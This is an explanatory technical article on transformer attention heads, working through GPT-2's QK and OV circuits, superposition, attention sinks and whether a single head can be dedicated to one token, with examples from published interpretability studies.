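# Attention-head superposition and whether a single head can be dedicated to one token in a transformer

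## How an attention head reads tokens, and what is special about the first layer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Units called attention heads move information between tokens. At each position in the text, a head selects earlier positions and copies transformed information from them.

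Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, often start with the first layer of attention heads. They sometimes conclude that a head is dedicated to one particular token. Whether that can be true depends on the arithmetic inside the head.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A token is not always a whole word. For example, a model may receive "Libertarian" as "Liber" followed by "tarian" (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). A space before a word can also change how it is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tokenizer that treats " Ralph", with a space in front, as one token, but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when it comes straight after an opening quotation mark. Anyone making a claim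 about how a head handles "Ralph" therefore has to specify which vocabulary entry they mean.

The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, from a table that it learned in training. In GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, an embedding has 768 numbers. Attention by itself takes almost no account of word order, so GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position (there are 1,024 positions). The input at position i is then

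x_i = embedding of the token at i + embedding of position i

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one vector per position and runs through the whole network. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original embeddings plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from single components.

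### One head, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "keep that in" and the model has to predict the next token. For a head working at the position of "in", that position is the destination, d, and the positions the head may read from are the sources, s. The sources are the destination itself and every position before it, because a mask removes all later positions.

The head first multiplies the destination's vector by a learned matrix W_Q, which gives a query. It multiplies each source's vector by another matrix W_K, which gives a key. Queries and keys are much shorter than the vectors in the stream: in GPT-2 small they have 64 numbers, and this length is the head dimension, d_head. The score for a source is the dot product of the destination's query with that source's key, after scaling:

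score(s,d) = (W_Q x_d)·(W_K x_s) / sqrt(d_head)

The divisor, which is 8 when the head dimension is 64, keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Large scores make the gradients of the next step tiny, which slows learning.

That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. If "keep", "that" and "in" have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a modest lead in score gives "keep" most of the attention. The weights always sum to one, so the head distributes its full attention even when no source scores highly.

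Finally the head multiplies each source's vector by a matrix W_V, which gives a value of 64 numbers, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_O that brings it back to 768 numbers. The head adds this to the stream at the destination:

output(d) = sum over s of attention(d,s) W_O W_V x_s

In the example, nearly everything that the head writes at "in" comes from "keep".

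Vaswani and colleagues described a network that joins the results of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. This equivalence makes it reasonable to speak of what a single head does. However, later layers receive only the sum, and the architecture doesn't require each head's contribution to make sense alone. Some newer models also tie heads together more closely than GPT-2 does. In grouped-query attention, which Barez and colleagues list among the features of Meta's Llama 3, several heads share one set of keys and values.

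### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices work in two pairs. The dot product in the score expands to x_d^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_s, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product. Likewise, the output and value matrices affect the head's output only through W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the vectors passed between the two matrices in each pair have only 64 entries.

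A thought experiment in the same paper shows how separate the two are. We run the model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity was in the choice of where to attend.

The effect on predictions is easiest to see in a model with a single attention layer and no MLP. There the stream goes straight to the unembedding, a matrix that converts each vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A head in such a model implements rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C". Elhage and colleagues named these rules skip-trigrams, where A is the source token, B the destination token and C the predicted token. They found many in the weights of small models they had trained.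 For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the logit for "nes" rises, as in "Knesset". If " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token is "R", the logit for "alph" rises. They described a one-layer model as a collection of such rules plus ordinary two-token statistics, such as "Obama" following "Barack", although critics have objected that it can compute more than that.

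A head represents the strength of a skip-trigram as a product of two factors rather than storing the skip-trigram as a unit. The strength is f(a,b,c) = f1(a,b) f2(a,c), where a is the source token, b the destination and c the prediction. The QK circuit supplies f1 and the OV circuit supplies f2. Because f2 does not depend on the destination token, the head writes the same output for a given amount of attention to "keep", whichever token is attending.

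Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two English idioms. Suppose one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To do so it must attend to "keep" from "in" and also from "at", and its OV circuit must turn "keep" into higher logits for "mind" and for "bay". The same weights then also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With invented numbers, let the OV circuit add 2 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay" at full attention:

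| Destination token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| "at" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Changing the attention weights scales a whole row up or down but leaves the 2 to 3 ratio between the columns unchanged, so this head favours "in bay" over "in mind" no matter how training adjusts its QK circuit.

Elhage and colleagues call such combinations bugs and report seeing them often, but judge that the trade is probably good for the model overall. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's predictions. Other parts of the network can offset some of the damage, for instance if the direct path from "in" to the output lowers the score for "bay" after every "in". Two heads would remove the problem if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and raised the score for "mind", while the other attended to "keep" only from "at" and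 raised the score for "bay". Handling the single source token "keep" correctly here therefore takes two heads, which complicates the idea of one head per token.

### Why token identity is a well-posed subject in layer 0

The first layer of heads is usually called layer 0. Its heads read the stream before any other component has written to it, so each vector they receive depends only on one token and its position. We can therefore calculate how strongly a head favours attending from one token to another without running the model on any text. The results for all pairs form a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. In GPT-2, each head's table has 50,257 squared entries, or about 2.5 billion.

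Kamoda and colleagues worked this out for the real first layer of GPT-2, including details that the simplified formulas above omit. Since each input is a token embedding plus a position embedding, multiplying out the score gives six terms:

- destination token with source token (the vocabulary-by-vocabulary table)
- destination position with source position
- destination position with source token
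- destination token with source position
- a bias that depends on the source token alone
- a bias that depends on the source position alone

The table's entries can be interpreted. For example, in head 7's row for "iens", the two highest of the 50,257 entries are for " sap" and "Al", the first parts of "sapiens" and "Aliens".

The table also doesn't fully determine where a head attends, because attention depends on position too. Kamoda and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the heads they examined, the two mixed terms mattered less than the others, and both purely positional terms mattered a good deal. Head 7 attends more to nearby tokens whatever they are, so a high entry in the table does not guarantee attention to a token far back in the text.

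Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before the heads read each vector, GPT-2 rescales it by a factor that depends on both token and position. This factor nearly separates into a token part and a position part because token and position embeddings are almost uncorrelated. The position part is constant except at the first and last positions, so a token's row and column can be interpreted the same way across most of a text.

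The six-way split relies on GPT-2 adding learned position vectors to the embeddings. Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. These models add no position vectors to the residual stream. They still have a token table, but a different one for each distance between source and destination.

The first layer's output is just as easy to analyze. Apart from the position part, a head that attends to a token writes a fixed vector for that token, W_O W_V times its embedding. In a one-layer model, another table of about 2.5 billion entries gives the resulting logits. In GPT-2, eleven more layers process that vector before the model makes a prediction, so much of its effect depends on the later layers' weights.

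None of this carries over to later layers. A head there reads a stream to which earlier heads have already added information from other positions, so the token at a position may be a poor guide to what the stream holds there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. A head in the middle of the network attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the word "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries, which a token table for that head would not have shown. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

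For this reason, researchers now usually describe later heads in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the network represents internally, and describe heads in terms of tokens only in the early layers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah treats token embeddings as something like a set of very simple features, one per token, that serve as a basis in very early layers.

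### More features than dimensions

Even in layer 0, a head cannot set the entries of its table independently. All 2.5 billion entries come from one query and one key per token, at 64 numbers each, or about 6.4 million numbers in total. Networks often face this kind of shortage, and the standard account of how they handle it began with neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes others look faintly active, but sparse features are seldom active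 together and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It would explain why many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for all the features, and that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Tokens are natural candidates for superposition because, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) observes, language models have to represent more than fifty thousand of them in at most a few thousand dimensions. Researchers later applied the idea to attention, where both the dimensions within a head and the heads themselves are scarce. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in its first layer for 50,257 tokens.

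## What it means for a head to be dedicated to one token

GPT-2 small has far too few first-layer heads for every token to have its own. Someone who says that a head "is for" the token "keep" usually means only that this particular head is associated with this particular token. That claim is still vague about what role "keep" must play in the text and how much the head may also be used for other tokens.

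### Source, destination or output

A skip-trigram, "A earlier, B now, so predict C", has three slots, and "keep" could fill any of them:

- As the source, "keep" is the token that the head attends to from later positions.
- As the destination, "keep" is the current token, and the head does something there that it doesn't do at other tokens.
- As the output, "keep" is the token whose logit the head raises, wherever the head was attending.

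The rule that predicts "nes" when "Israel" came earlier and the current token is "K" involves three different tokens, so a head with that rule could equally be called an "Israel head", a "K head" or a "nes head". In other rules, one token fills two slots. Elhage and colleagues found that once "lambda" has appeared, a dollar sign and backslash lead the model to predict "lambda" again, as in the typesetting language LaTeX. They estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models do a significant amount of copying like this. For a copying head, the source and the output are usually the same token, but the destination is still a separate slot.

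In the first layer, a claim about "keep" as destination concerns the row for "keep" in the head's token table, and a claim about it as source concerns the column. The column is harder to interpret because the softmax compares scores only within a row. Adding 5 to every score in the row for "in" would leave the attention from "in" unchanged. A score of 6 for "keep" could therefore be the highest in one row and unremarkable in another. Elhage and colleagues note this problem and see no clearly right way to normalise the scores. One workable approach is to rank "keep" within each row and count the rows in which it comes near the top.

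Researchers can also run the model on text and average the attention. HeadVis, a tool by Luger and colleagues, lists each head's top destination tokens and top source tokens separately. For the head that responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, places dominated both lists.

### Four conditions

If "keep" is the source, a head dedicated to it has to meet four conditions:

1. The head responds to "keep" wherever "keep" occurs.
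2. It responds to no other token.
3. No other head does the same job for "keep".
4. What the head writes concerns "keep".

Researchers can check the first two conditions by counting misses and false alarms. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) did this for GPT-2 heads that respond to repeated words. It counted a miss when a repeated word gave less than 0.01 of its attention to its first occurrence, and a false alarm when the attention for a word that had not appeared before exceeded 0.1. The same approach would work for "keep", although the result depends on the thresholds.

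False alarms are a harder test of dedication than misses because any single token is rare. Suppose that "keep" makes up one token in 5,000, and that a head never misses it and responds to only 1% of other tokens. In 5,000 tokens of text, the head responds once to "keep" and about 50 times to other tokens, so about 98% of its responses are false alarms.

Both conditions also apply to all the text the model processes. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a post on removing superposition from attention heads, warns that a head's behaviour on part of the training text can't define its function, since the head may do something else on other text. Luger and colleagues found that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 known for measuring the width of text lines also connected the pieces of split words and years.

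The first condition excludes a head that attends to the token from only some destinations. In the earlier example of the two idioms, one head attended to "keep" only from "in" and another only from "at", so neither is dedicated to "keep" in the strict sense. Each could still be the only head that implements its own skip-trigram. A researcher who finds such a head should attribute the skip-trigram to it without claiming that it is dedicated to the token.

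Checking the third condition requires looking at more than one head. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and does the same job. Similarly, even if one head handles "keep" perfectly, another may do the same. It would then be wrong to call either one the "keep" head, and removing one might change little. Checking this condition for a claim about GPT-2 small's first layer means examining all 12 heads.

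The fourth condition is necessary because attention and output come from different weights, so a head can give a token nearly all its attention and write nothing about it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a toy construction in which a single head counts the characters since the last line break. By default the head puts all its attention on the newline token, for which it writes zero. Each token after the newline takes a small fixed share of attention, α, and adds a vector with length proportional to the token's character count. With an α of 0.02, the newline still has 80% of the attention after ten tokens, but the whole output comes from those ten.

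Judged by its attention, this is a newline head, but its output is a character count. The newline still matters because it absorbs the attention that the other tokens don't take. Without it, the shares of the ten tokens would have to add up to one. If they stayed equal, the head would output the average length of a token instead of the total number of characters. So a token can be essential to a head's function even though the head's output contains no information about it. Under the fourth condition, a head counts as dedicated to "keep" only if its output carries something specific to "keep" that affects a prediction or a later layer.

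### One token per head, a clean division, or an overlap

The four conditions describe a single head and a single token. When people talk about a whole layer, "one head per token" can refer to three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tokens per head in GPT-2 small's first layer | Heads per token | Can it involve superposition across heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per head | 1 | One for 12 tokens, none for the other 50,245 | No |
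| Clean division into groups | About 4,188 on average | One | No |
| Overlapping assignments | Any number | Several, for at least some tokens | Yes |

In a clean division, each token has exactly one head, but a head can serve thousands of tokens. The conditions still apply if we replace "keep" with "the group that includes keep". The groups can differ in size, so one head could serve ten punctuation marks and another 20,000 rare word pieces. A clean division rules out superposition across heads, since each token's function stays inside one head, but it allows bottleneck superposition, in which one head distinguishes more tokens than its head dimension has independent directions. We should expect some bottleneck superposition in a head with 4,188 tokens and 64 dimensions.

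Superposition across heads requires the heads to overlap, but the layer must also store more attentional features than it has heads, by spreading features over several of them. Two heads that duplicate each other overlap completely, yet the layer gains no extra capacity from the overlap. GPT-2 small may contain a mild case of this duplication, since Balogh found two first-layer heads that both respond to any repeated token.

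Training can divide work cleanly among heads in simple settings. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that in an idealised attention layer that learns linear relationships from examples in its input, each head ends up solving a separate task. It also proves that the best single-head model has an error larger by a factor equal to the number of heads. However, the heads in that proof divide up regression tasks, which are very different from the tokens of a vocabulary.

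A trained image classifier provides a closer parallel. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, studied a small transformer that sorts pictures into 100 categories. They found that each head specialised in a subset of the categories, most clearly in the last blocks. This divides the heads by what the network predicts, but doesn't show what they attend to.

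*Less Is More* (2025) found substantial overlap in the positions that attention heads in one large language model attended to most. It examined Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 20,000 tokens into its work on a competition mathematics problem, and compared the top 4,000 or so positions for each of the 32 heads in one layer. Two unrelated heads would share about a fifth of these positions by chance, and two heads might also overlap because both favour recent tokens, for example. The result counts against the idea that each head needs its own part of the text, but it doesn't show how the heads treat particular vocabulary entries.

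### BERT's separator token

The best-known case of heads concentrating on a single token comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's input marks the end of each passage with a special separator token. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia extracts through a version with 144 heads. Each extract had at most 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half.

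Clark and colleagues found that heads working at the separator's own position gave more than 90% of their attention to the separators. This is evidence against the explanation that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because those heads should then attend broadly over the passage. They also calculated how much BERT's training loss would change with a slight change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect on the loss.

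"What Does BERT Look At?" concludes that attending to the separator probably works as a "no-op" when a head's real function doesn't apply. Head 10 in layer 8 fits this description. It attends from direct objects to their verbs, picking the right word 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule based on a fixed distance. It mostly attends to the separator from words that aren't nouns.

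Many of these heads fail the third condition, because heads throughout the middle layers also attend heavily to the separator, and they appear to fail the fourth, though they would seem dedicated to the separator if we looked only at average attention. The evidence on the fourth condition is good but incomplete, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. It doesn't show what would happen if the separator were removed and the attention had to go elsewhere, which would ruin the count in the newline construction.

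### A different favourite in each text

A more recent BERT study seems to come closer to one token per head. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) concluded that BERT's attention mechanism tends to assign each head its own token. They used a 12-layer BERT with 12 heads per layer and 128-token texts, and analyzed individual heads mainly in the last layer.

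Halevi and colleagues' measure uses the 64-number vector that a head produces at each position, before the output matrix is applied. They took the dot product of these vectors for every pair of positions, which gives a 128 by 128 table of similarities for each head. They then identified the token that occurred most often in each head's strongest pairs. This dominant token appeared in most of those pairs. Over 1,000 texts, the 12 heads tended to have different dominant tokens. The paper charts how many distinct dominant tokens there were but doesn't state an average.

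One example in the paper is a text about policing at British airports. Five of the eight pairs listed for head 8 include "airport", mostly paired with another "airport" or with "airports". Head 7 is less clearly dedicated to one token. Seven of its 18 listed pairs include "1974", but "central" and "government" each appear in six.

There are two problems with treating these favourites as tokens that the heads attend to. First, both tokens in a pair are destinations, and two destinations get similar outputs if they attend to the same sources. Halevi and colleagues found that nearly all heads in the last layers attend mainly to punctuation that separates sentences or clauses, so "war" and "central" might form a strong pair just because both attend to the same comma. Second, the dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a position with an unusually long output vector will score highly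 with many others and could become the favourite for that reason alone.

We should also expect different heads to have different favourite tokens by chance. If each of the 12 heads were assigned a favourite at random from a text's 80 different tokens, the expected number of distinct favourites would be 80 × (1 − (79/80)^12), or about 11.2. Real heads' favourites aren't random, and common words would reduce this number somewhat, but nearly 12 different favourites among 12 heads would still be weak evidence of specialisation.

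For a head to be dedicated to one token, its favourite token would also have to stay the same from text to text, which Halevi and colleagues didn't test. They describe the favourite as specific to each input. Most texts don't contain "airport", so head 8 must have other favourites in those texts. They do write that the heads behave independently of the text, but their evidence shows only which of the 128 positions have strong similarities, summed over 20,000 texts, and not which tokens are at those positions.

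A direct test would be to count how often head 8 favours "airport", compared with the other heads, across every text that contains the word. I expect the preference to depend heavily on the text.

Halevi and colleagues report that head 8 links identical tokens across the whole input, so the token it attends to most is likely to be whichever word the text repeats.

### One job for any token

A head can be highly specialised without being dedicated to one token. The clearest example is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) of GPT-2 small, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) analyses in detail. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because they tend to copy earlier words. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

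The weights of 10.7 show that it treats most tokens the same way, although on this sentence alone it looks like a head for "love", the token it both attends to and suppresses. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also gave the head a query representing the prediction of one token and compared its attention scores for all possible source tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score.

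To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they used ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring the effect. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change was 23.1% as large as when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the effect on this measure. Restricting only the output explained 81.1%, and restricting only the attention explained 95.2%, so more of the unexplained behaviour comes from what the head outputs than from where it attends.

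Head 10.7 meets the fourth condition for the token "love" but clearly fails the second. It also fails the first, because it attends strongly to "love" only when the model is already predicting "love". A first-layer head couldn't work this way, since no earlier layer has made a prediction. Head 10.7 fails the third condition too, because head 11.10 also suppresses copying. McDougall and colleagues tested both heads on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then hands something to John, whose name the model should predict. When they removed three heads that copy the correct name, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that compensation.

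Earlier researchers had found heads like 10.7 in narrower tests. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, the heads made the model less likely to predict the correct name. In random sequences that repeat, they made it less likely to predict the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues found that heads which scored highly on one test also tended to score highly on the other, and they attribute both behaviours, which had seemed separate, to copy suppression.

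## Whether a head can be built for one token, and what it does when that token is absent

None of the trained heads described so far meets all four conditions for dedication. This is because such a head is of little use in training, not because attention can't produce one. We can write down weights for a first-layer head that responds to "keep" and to almost nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in making the head do nothing when the text doesn't contain "keep".

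### Pointing a query at one embedding

The construction depends on the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before its heads read the stream. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) showed that this step subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then scales the result to a fixed length, the square root of the number of entries. For GPT-2 small's 768 entries, that length is about 27.7. GPT-2 then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but the head's own weights can undo this, so for the construction all the vectors a head reads lie on a sphere.

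If we take the sphere's radius as 1 and set positions aside, the squared distance between two normalised embeddings is 2 minus twice their dot product. The dot product is therefore 1 for "keep" with itself and less than 1 for "keep" with any token at a different point, so a query that points along the embedding of "keep" scores "keep" above every other token.

This can fail when the vectors differ in length. A token whose embedding pointed in almost the same direction as "keep" but was twice as long would get almost twice the score. Brody and colleagues showed that no query can give a vector the highest score if it lies inside the region enclosed by the other vectors. They called such vectors "unselectable". They trained a four-layer language model with only 8 numbers per vector and did not scale the vectors to a common length. In the first layer, 51% of the vectors were unselectable, and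 in the later layers 32% to 37% were. With scaling, none were. Brody and colleagues expect the effect to matter less in large models, because a vector with hundreds of dimensions is less likely to be surrounded by others.

The query also has to be the same at every position, since the head should find "keep" from anywhere later in the text. GPT-2 makes this easy because it adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to each query. If the query weights are zero, only the bias remains, and every destination has the same query. The score of a source s is then

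score(s) = β × similarity("keep", s)

where β is a scale that we can choose freely. Of the six terms into which Kamoda and colleagues split GPT-2's attention scores, this head uses only the one that depends on the source token alone. In a model without query biases, the head could read any direction that all the embeddings share.

We can make the attention as sharp as we like by raising β. Suppose β is 40 and the token most similar to "keep" is "keeps", with a similarity of 0.72. The scores are then 40 for "keep" and 28.8 for "keeps". Even in a text of 1,024 tokens with one "keep" and 1,023 copies of "keeps", "keep" would get 98.6% of the attention. The position vectors in GPT-2's inputs shift these similarities a little, so a real head would need some margin. The OV circuit can then read along the same direction and write something useful, such as a higher logit for "mind".

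### What happens when the token is absent

The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when its intended token is missing. For example, suppose a head intended for "the" gives "the" a score of 8, "of" a score of 5 and all other tokens a score of 0. In a ten-token text that contains both words once, "the" gets about 95% of the attention. If we replace "the" with another word, "of" gets about 94%, because its score is now well above the others. The head therefore meets the first condition for dedication but fails the second.

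The OV circuit is linear, and the embeddings of the 50,256 tokens other than "keep" almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. If they do, an OV circuit that writes zero for all of them also writes zero for "keep", so it can't solve the problem by writing nothing for the wrong tokens. In the construction above, the head writes 72% as much when it attends to "keeps" as when it attends to "keep".

A head can still rely mainly on its OV circuit if approximate selection is good enough. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in a model trained on Python code, with most of its weights forced to zero to make its computations easier to trace. One head spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text, and a single channel of its value vector detects open brackets. The head therefore writes the average of this channel,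 which the model uses to measure how deeply lists are nested.

Averaging dilutes each token's contribution as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues exploited this by making a nested list very long, which led the model to close it as though it were not nested. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A head that found a single "keep" by averaging would have the same problem, since its output after 1,000 tokens would be a hundredth of its output after ten. Tokens similar to "keep" would add to the error. With even attention over ten tokens, one "keep" contributes 0.1, while two copies of "keeps" contribute 0.144.

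### Giving the attention somewhere to go

The usual solution is an attention sink, which is a position, often the first in the text, that receives a head's attention when no relevant token is present. For a head dedicated to "keep", the sink must score below "keep" but above every other token, and the head must write almost nothing when it attends to the sink.

In the example, we can put the sink halfway between the two similarities, at 0.86:

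| Source | Similarity, or equivalent | Score at β = 40 | Attention when only this source and the sink compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 1 | 40 | 0.996 |
| Sink | 0.86 | 34.4 | – |
| "keeps" | 0.72 | 28.8 | 0.004 |

The score for "keep" is 5.6 higher than the sink's, which is 5.6 higher than the score for "keeps". A token that scores 5.6 higher than another gets about 270 times as much attention.

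Placing the sink at the halfway point gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but false alarms matter more for a rare token. Raising the sink to 0.9 reduces the attention to "keep" only slightly, from 99.6% to 98.2%, and cuts the attention to "keeps" from 0.4% to less than 0.1%.

The length of the text also matters, because a longer text can contain more rivals to the single sink. With the sink at 0.86 and no "keep" in the text, 100 copies of "keeps" would together take 27% of the attention. Doubling β to 80 would cut their share to about 0.1%, but for any fixed β, a long enough text can contain enough rivals to outweigh the sink. A head with fixed weights can therefore be dedicated to a token only up to some length of text.

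A sink can't make up for scores that are too close together. If we add a sink with a score of 6.5 to the earlier example, "the" gets only about 78% of the attention when it is present, and "of" still gets about 18% when "the" is absent. We also have to double all the scores. "The" then gets 95% when it is present, and when it is absent, the sink gets 95% and "of" gets 5%.

GPT-2 can build such a sink at the first position, which is available from every destination and has its own position vector. The head can score each source against a mixture of the "keep" direction and the first-position direction, with the proportions setting the height of the sink. This doesn't need an extra dimension, because each source's key is still a single number. The construction has trouble when "keep" is the first token, because the head must then write something for "keep" and nothing for the sink at the same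 position. Many newer models avoid this conflict by beginning each text with a special marker.

Training can produce this arrangement. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. The scores were about 7 for the apostrophe, about 2 for the marker and 0 or less for everything else, so the apostrophe led the marker by about 5, close to the 5.6 in our example. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the text it examined, this head's value vector was shortest for the marker and longest for the apostrophe. The head therefore adds little to the stream when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

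### Whether a sink is necessary

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks can't be solved without an attention sink. In one such task, each sequence starts with a marker, and one later token is a trigger. The model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker, at the trigger and zero at every other position. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention to the marker has to approach 100% at every position except the trigger.

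The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives a substantial share of its attention to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. It can do this only if its OV circuit writes almost nothing for those tokens. But the head needs the same OV circuit to report those tokens at the trigger, so the circuit can't write almost nothing for them. The result is weaker with several layers, where at least one layer must put nearly all its attention on the marker at some position other than the trigger.

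The result doesn't apply directly to our "keep" head. Ran-Milo's trigger is the destination token, and the active head has to read many different sources, whereas a head dedicated to "keep" as a source needs to read only one. Its OV circuit can discard part of what it reads from other tokens, and it would need no sink if the embedding of "keep" had a component that no other embedding shared. The reason for a sink in our construction is that embeddings are crowded, so "keeps" still produces 72% of the output that "keep" does.

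Both arguments depend on the softmax. Ran-Milo also considered ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that zeroes negative scores and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its weights don't have to sum to one, so a head can attend to nothing. Such a model can solve the trigger task exactly with no attention to the marker. In Ran-Milo's experiments, the trained ReLU models gave it almost no attention, while the softmax models developed strong sinks. For the "keep" head, we could subtract 0.86 from every similarity before applying the ReLU. "Keep" would get a weight of 0.14 times the scale, and "keeps" would get exactly zero.

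### What a dedicated head costs

In GPT-2 small, a head's four matrices have 768 × 64 weights each, or 196,608 in total, excluding biases. A single rule needs only four directions: one to recognise the destination, one to recognise the source, one to read from the source and one to write along. Its QK and OV circuits therefore both have rank one, and it needs 4 × 768, or 3,072, weights, which is a sixty-fourth of the head.

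Many different weights give the same QK and OV circuits, so the raw parameter count overstates a head's capacity. Counting only the numbers that can vary independently in these circuits gives 188,416 for the whole head and 3,070 for the single rule. The ratio falls from 64 to about 61, which hardly changes the argument.

A head that served only "keep" would therefore leave more than 98% of its weights unused. Training would tend to use them for other rules if those rules improved the model's predictions. The rules would still compete for attention, because all 64 dimensions feed into one set of attention weights.

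The circuits of Gao and colleagues show that a trained model can fit a useful rule into one dimension. One of their models has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The head that does this uses one query-key channel to detect an opening quotation mark of either kind, and one value channel that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so even this simple rule serves two tokens. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's attention layers with thousands of heads that each write along one direction. They designed each head to capture a single interaction between features, which the original model may have handled with part of one head or spread over several.

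### When training might pay the price

A dedicated head makes more sense for a token that occurs often. Suppose again that "keep" makes up one token in 5,000, spread at random. It would then be absent from about 81% of texts of 1,024 tokens, and the head would be of no use in those texts. In real text, a word tends to occur several times in some documents and not at all in others, so the share of texts without "keep" would be even higher.

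A token being common isn't enough to make a head for it useful. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20 in English, so a head for "the" would almost always have something to attend to. But nearly every long text contains "the", so its presence somewhere earlier gives the model almost no information. A head for a very common token is more useful if it also uses position, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does, or if the token is the destination rather than the token attended to.

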